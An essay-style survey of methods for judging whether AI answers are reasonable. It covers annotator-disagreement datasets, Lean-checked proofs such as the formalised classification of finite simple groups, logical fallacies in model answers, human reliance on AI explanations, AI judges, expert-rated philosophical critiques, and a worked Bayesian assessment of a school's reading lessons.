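Some researchers now treat disagreement as something for models to predict. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that included 500 inference items, for which four annotators had given labels and explanations. One item pairs "yeah i can believe that" with "I agree with what you said". Two annotators thought the second sentence followed and two thought it might or might not be true. Systems had to predict either the proportion of annotators who would choose each label or each annotator's labels. On the second task, the best system had an error rate of 0.124, compared with 0.345 for always guessing the most common label. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the system would predict a new annotator's judgements.

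In the full dataset, VariErr, the four annotators also reviewed every label and explanation and judged whether it was valid, in order to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. The competition left these reviews out, so a system could score points by predicting an annotator's mistakes. *EVADE* (2025) uses explanations written by language models to look for such mistakes. Asking for reasons seems a better way to find them than counting votes, because an annotator who reads a colleague's explanation may notice something that both had missed. The result is still a judgement by people or models, but it covers the grounds for a label as well as the label itself.

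Other evaluations treat human disagreement as a sign that a text is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text classification in general, found that 13 models agreed with a human annotator about 89% of the time on texts where two other people agreed, but only 66% where those two disagreed. The study concludes that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguity in the texts or instructions, not from errors that only models make. That is plausible, but people and models could also make the same errors on difficult texts.

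Some papers still define success as agreement with people. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) defines an accurate system as one that emulates "typical human inference". This definition often gives the right result. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), for example, models treated a sales associate's accusation that a girl had stolen as fact. Human readers rejected that inference. The accusation may be some reason to believe that she stole, but the text doesn't state that she did.

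A dataset can also label strict and looser inferences separately. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alex, who forgot his bag and tells a supermarket cashier that he needs to buy one. "Alex needs to purchase a bag" is *explicitly* entailed, while "The grocery store does not provide free bags" is *implied*. Models trained on four older datasets recognised at least 90% of the explicit cases but only 50% to 71% of the implied ones. The separate labels are useful because someone checking a citation may want only explicit support. But the paper defines both kinds as "definitely correct" given the text, which is too strong for the implied example, because the store might provide free bags that Alex doesn't know about.

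Where mistakes have serious consequences, researchers may return to the strict standard. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which tests legal reasoning about contracts, instructs annotators to judge strict entailment, "not general plausibility or likely interpretation". For example, if a company *must* disclose information to its affiliates, it follows that it *may* do so. Annotators still have to apply this standard, so they can disagree about what a clause means.

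Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid using annotators by having models write proofs in a simple formal language, which a program then checks. They tested 24 models and found that many wrote proofs with faulty steps that the same models rejected when shown those steps alone. The program can establish that a step is faulty without consulting a reader, but only because the premises and conclusions are already in formal notation.

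## How can an AI answer be tested for reasonableness?

Mathematicians now use proof-checking programs like Arkoudas and Batzoglou's on much longer arguments. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the company Axiom Math, announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube that leave it looking the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to turn the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs.

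Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers leaves out obvious steps, but Lean needs all of them. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones and from a few axioms. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the kernel has versions in several programming languages and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Nobody has to find the proof convincing, or even read it. When Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, he released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary proof. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and expressed full confidence in the proof the next day.

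Experts had accepted a flawed argument for one part of the classification. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem with a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the argument dates from 1986 and relies on a claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49). The mistake went unnoticed for about 40 years. Axiom's team then proved the theorem in a different way, with help from two specialists. Mathematicians' acceptance of the 1986 argument therefore did not make it a valid proof, even though the theorem is true.

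### What a proof checker leaves to people

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) drafted a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups seven years before Axiom's proof. The theorem, that every finite simple group belongs to one of several families, takes only a few lines, and most of the content is in the definitions. If someone had mistakenly defined "simple" so that only groups with a prime number of elements qualified, Lean would have accepted a very short proof of a statement that looked just like the classification. People therefore have to read the definitions, but not the millions of lines that prove the theorem.

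They must also check the axioms. To state theorems without proving them, Van Doorn's draft included an axiom from which any claim follows. That was harmless in a draft, but with the same axiom Lean would accept a proof that 1 equals 2. According to the Lean manual, false axioms undermine proofs, and the software automatically lists the axioms each proof depends on. Some proofs depend on substantial axioms. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Axiom proved seven theorems related to an extended form of the Riemann hypothesis, using three published theorems as axioms. The computer check covers everything except whether those three theorems are true and whether Axiom stated them faithfully.

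OpenAI split the checking between people and software when one of its models solved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They approved it but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. They took responsibility for what the claim meant and relied on Lean's kernel to check that it followed.

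### Fallacies in ordinary language

AI answers are rarely in formal notation, but another program can translate simple arguments into it. In *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models 383 short problems and asked what, if anything, followed. A separate model translated the answers into formal notation without seeing the premises, and a program then checked whether the premises entailed each answer. Any entailed answer counted as correct, even if it only repeated a premise.

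The researchers generated the problems from a psychological theory that predicts where people go wrong. In one example, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. We then learn that Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't follow, because Sally could have both a king and a jack while John has a queen and Mary has no ace. According to the theory, people treat the two alternatives as a question and Sally's king as its answer, so they drop the alternative about John too early.

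The study tested only for entailment. Sally's king may still be some reason to think that Mary has an ace, because it fits the first alternative well. Someone who said "Mary probably has an ace" might be reasonable, depending on how the players got their cards.

On average, models answered 40.6% of the logic problems correctly, with individual models ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Richardson and colleagues compared these results with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. The models that people preferred were no more likely to be correct, with a correlation of almost exactly zero. But a larger share of their mistakes were ones that the theory predicts people will make, with a correlation of 0.36, which is moderate and unlikely to be due to chance.

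Richardson and colleagues conclude that better models become more likely to commit human-like fallacies, which goes further than their results. If one model makes 200 errors and another makes 120, and each total includes 60 human-like fallacies, the share rises from 30% to 50% although the number of fallacies stays the same. The study found no significant link between a model's popularity on Chatbot Arena and how often it committed such fallacies overall. Voters there weren't judging these problems, so we can't infer that they like fallacies. A model's popularity was no guide to whether it reasoned correctly in the study. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

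Changing the order of the premises often removed the fallacy. Reversing the order turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers, though some of these answers might have changed anyway if the researchers had asked again. The order of premises makes no difference to what they entail, so asking a question with its premises in several orders is an easy test that needs no answer key. If the conclusion changes with the order, at least one of the answers depended on something other than what the premises support.

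### Do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, AI-written arguments seemed to increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the effect depends on the task.

Twenty-seven people tried to solve visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one piece missing. They chose an answer alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either in words or as a heat map of the picture. They could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation didn't improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose slightly after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

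Researchers got a different result with logic questions from an American law school admission test. They divided 80 people into four groups. Everyone saw the AI's answers to ten questions, six of which were correct, and three of the groups also saw something else.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
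| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and an AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given AI explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The uncorrected mistakes include cases where people rejected the AI's wrong answer but chose another wrong option. With only 20 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain.

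The difference may arise because readers can check an explanation of a verbal argument against the text, by looking up a premise and seeing whether the next sentence follows from it. With a visual puzzle, they have to match a description to the shapes. In a second experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw AI explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group that had AI help, though the differences between those groups could be due to chance.

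Developers who can't afford human raters often use AI models as judges instead. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap model that returns only a verdict and probabilities, with GPT-6 and other judges. JEV's accuracy was within about two points of GPT-6's when the question was whether supplied evidence supported an answer, but 7 to 28 points lower on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer. It was 13.5 points lower when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. All the language models tested as judges did little better than chance on long prose with no reference text to compare it with, yet they reported high confidence.

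### Rating arguments when nobody has the answer

Some questions have no answer key or reference text. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question *conceptual* if it has no accessible ground truth and no agreed method for settling it, but arguments can still make progress on it. Whether people have free will is a standard example. They suggest that people can often judge an argument about such a question more easily than its answer. For example, we may not know whether utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, is the right moral theory. But we can tell that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

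The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. AI models wrote 478 of them. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
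| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from centrality times strength |

The product of centrality and strength measures how far a critique should reduce someone's confidence in a position. Suppose that, according to a text, X and Y are independent, each has a probability of 1/2, and Z is true if either of them is. The probability of Z is then 75%. If X is false, it falls to 50%, a reduction of one third, so attacking X has a centrality of 1/3. If a critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 1/2, and it should reduce our confidence in Z by 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Calculating Z directly gives the same result. With X at 25%, the probability of Z is 1 − (0.75 × 0.5) = 62.5%, which is one sixth less than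 75%.

The instructions separate support from approval as far as possible. A critique gets a strength of zero if it consists only of the claim that most philosophers reject a view, or of a general complaint that a text doesn't justify its claims. A critique made up entirely of true statements can also have no strength, because those statements may not bear on the position.

To see how far experts agree, the researchers had four raters score the same 52 critiques and two others score some of them, without seeing one another's ratings. They combined the ratings into a single measure of distance, on which 0 is a perfect match. The raters' first scores were between 0.08 and 0.13 from the group's final average. The raters then met for seven or eight hours in total, with instructions to change a score only for reasons to do with the critique, not because others disagreed. Their final scores were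 0.06 to 0.07 from the average, while those of GPT-5, the best model, were 0.17 from it.

That comparison favours the raters a little, because the average includes their own scores but not GPT-5's. Comparing against one person's scores avoids this problem. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14, and GPT-5's differed by 0.21.

The experts could also agree on how strong a critique was while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true, as we would expect if they were judging support and not just rewarding conclusions they liked. But they are a small group who work on similar questions, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have agreed less. Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One concerned a critique that compares a person born without legs with a person whose legs were removed at birth by their government,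 and concludes that both are equally unfree to walk. The four experts' ratings of its strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83, partly because some found the comparison more intuitive than others did.

The researchers also tested whether models ranked critiques of the same text correctly. A model's error was larger when it reversed two critiques that Cooper had rated very differently. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Longer reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, doesn't carry over to this kind of question.

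Even the good scores need some care, because a model could do quite well by recognising who wrote a critique. Long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong, and critiques by models are weak more often than others. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One item in the dataset shows how a critique can sound right and have no force. Many philosophers hold that no conclusion about what people *ought* to do follows from premises that only describe how things *are*. The item offers a supposed counterexample:

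1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises seem to be descriptions, one of a person's belief and the other of how accurate her beliefs are. According to the critique, however, the first premise already contains an "ought".

Three experts gave this critique a strength of 0, 0 and 0.1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and rated it completely correct. Its explanation was that, although the first premise describes a belief, the belief's content implicitly introduces a moral claim.

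The critique fails because a report of a belief does not assert what the person believes. "Aunt Dahlia believes that there is a ghost in the attic" contains the word "ghost" but can be true in a world without ghosts. In the same way, Aunt Dahlia can believe that Bertie ought to marry Madeline even if nobody has any moral obligations, because she can be wrong. We can test this by removing the second premise. We still learn something about Aunt Dahlia, but we can't conclude anything about what Bertie ought to do.

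According to a better critique in the dataset, the "ought" enters through the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same three experts gave this critique a strength of 1.

Their agreement may be slightly too generous, because the second premise could also be true in a world without obligations, as long as Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs there. Neither premise alone entails an obligation, so a defender could ask why the second counts as a moral claim. The critic could reply that it commits us to a rule for turning her beliefs into obligations, which is more than a description. Whether the second premise is a moral claim matters to the argument, whereas the word "ought" inside a report of her beliefs does not.

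### Judging research proposals

Experts agree much less about whether a piece of research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise the AI safety proposals that experienced researchers prefer. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question, then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them.

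Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, they matched 68% of the time, counting only ratings that a researcher was strongly confident in. For the final test, the researchers also required the two proposals being compared to differ by at least two points. That left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that other experts agree with the labels 77% of the time.

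The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. This is only just better than chance, since guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%. Every other model scored within that range. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored close to 60% too. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

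The models also made some identifiable mistakes. Showing a pair of proposals in the opposite order changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

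It is harder to say what a high score would mean. Anthropic's summary explains that the researchers had to use human judgement as ground truth, and so looked for cases where people agree. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that experts make mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability p, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

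This gives a p of about 0.87. A model that matched such an expert 60% of the time would then be right about 64% of the time. But if the experts share a mistaken preference, such as one for topics fashionable in their field, they could agree just as often and be right less often. A model without that preference would lose points for disagreeing with them.

One reader of an online summary of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that the models had written little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Carrying out a sample of the proposals would be a better check on both the researchers' and the models' judgements, but people would still have to judge how much the results mattered.

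### Assessing one answer step by step

Most answers mix parts that a machine could check with parts that only people can judge, so it helps to assess them separately. Suppose a head teacher asks an AI model whether extra reading lessons have worked. The model answers that they have, because the 40 pupils with the lowest autumn scores took the lessons and their average rose from 52 to 61 by spring. It adds that the school should therefore offer the lessons to every pupil.

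We start by listing the assumptions, most of which go unstated in an ordinary answer. Here, they are that the figures are correct, that the two tests were equally hard, that these pupils would not have improved much without the lessons, that other pupils would benefit as they did, and that the benefit would be worth the cost. We then test each step as if its assumptions were true, and only afterwards ask whether we have good reason to accept them.

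| Step | Main assumption | Support if we grant the assumption | Is the assumption warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average rose by nine points | The figures are correct | Entailed | Yes, if they match the school's records |
| The lessons worked | The pupils would otherwise have improved very little | Strong | Doubtful |
| Other pupils would benefit too | Better readers respond to the lessons as weaker ones do | Strong, if the lessons worked | The answer gives no evidence |
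| The school should offer the lessons to everyone | The benefit is worth the cost | Strong, if the earlier steps hold | People have to weigh the alternatives |

The second step needs some arithmetic. Suppose that before the spring test the lessons were as likely to work as not, and that a rise of nine points has a probability of 0.8 if they work. If the pupils would otherwise have improved very little, such a rise might have a probability of only 0.05 without any help from the lessons. The result then raises the probability that the lessons worked from 50% to

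0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 94%

But pupils chosen for their low scores often do better next time. Some of them had a bad day in autumn, and all of them have had months of ordinary teaching since. Suppose the school's records show that last year's 40 weakest readers gained eight points with no extra lessons. A gain of nine points is then quite likely even if the lessons do nothing. If its probability in that case is 0.6, the result raises the probability that the lessons worked to only

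0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

The spring scores still give some reason to believe that the lessons worked, but not enough for a head teacher who wants to be at least 80% sure before saying so.

Uncertainty also grows with each step. If there is a 57% chance that the lessons worked for the first 40 pupils and, if so, a 70% chance that they would help other pupils, the chance of both is 0.57 × 0.7, or about 40%. A school might still sensibly try cheap lessons at those odds, so the answer's recommendation could be defended even though its conclusion that the lessons worked would remain unsupported.

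Another assessor might replace 0.6 with 0.4, which would give a probability of 67%. Because the assumptions are written down, the two assessors can see exactly where they differ, and they could look for records from earlier years that bear on that number. A program can check the arithmetic, and an AI model can suggest assumptions they both missed.

Finally, suppose that 18 of the school's 20 teachers call the answer reasonable. The head teacher should record that separately from the table, along with who they were and what they had read. Their agreement helps predict how the staff will react, but it doesn't change the table. However, if one teacher mentions that the spring test was easier than the autumn one, the table needs another row, even if the other 19 have never thought about it.
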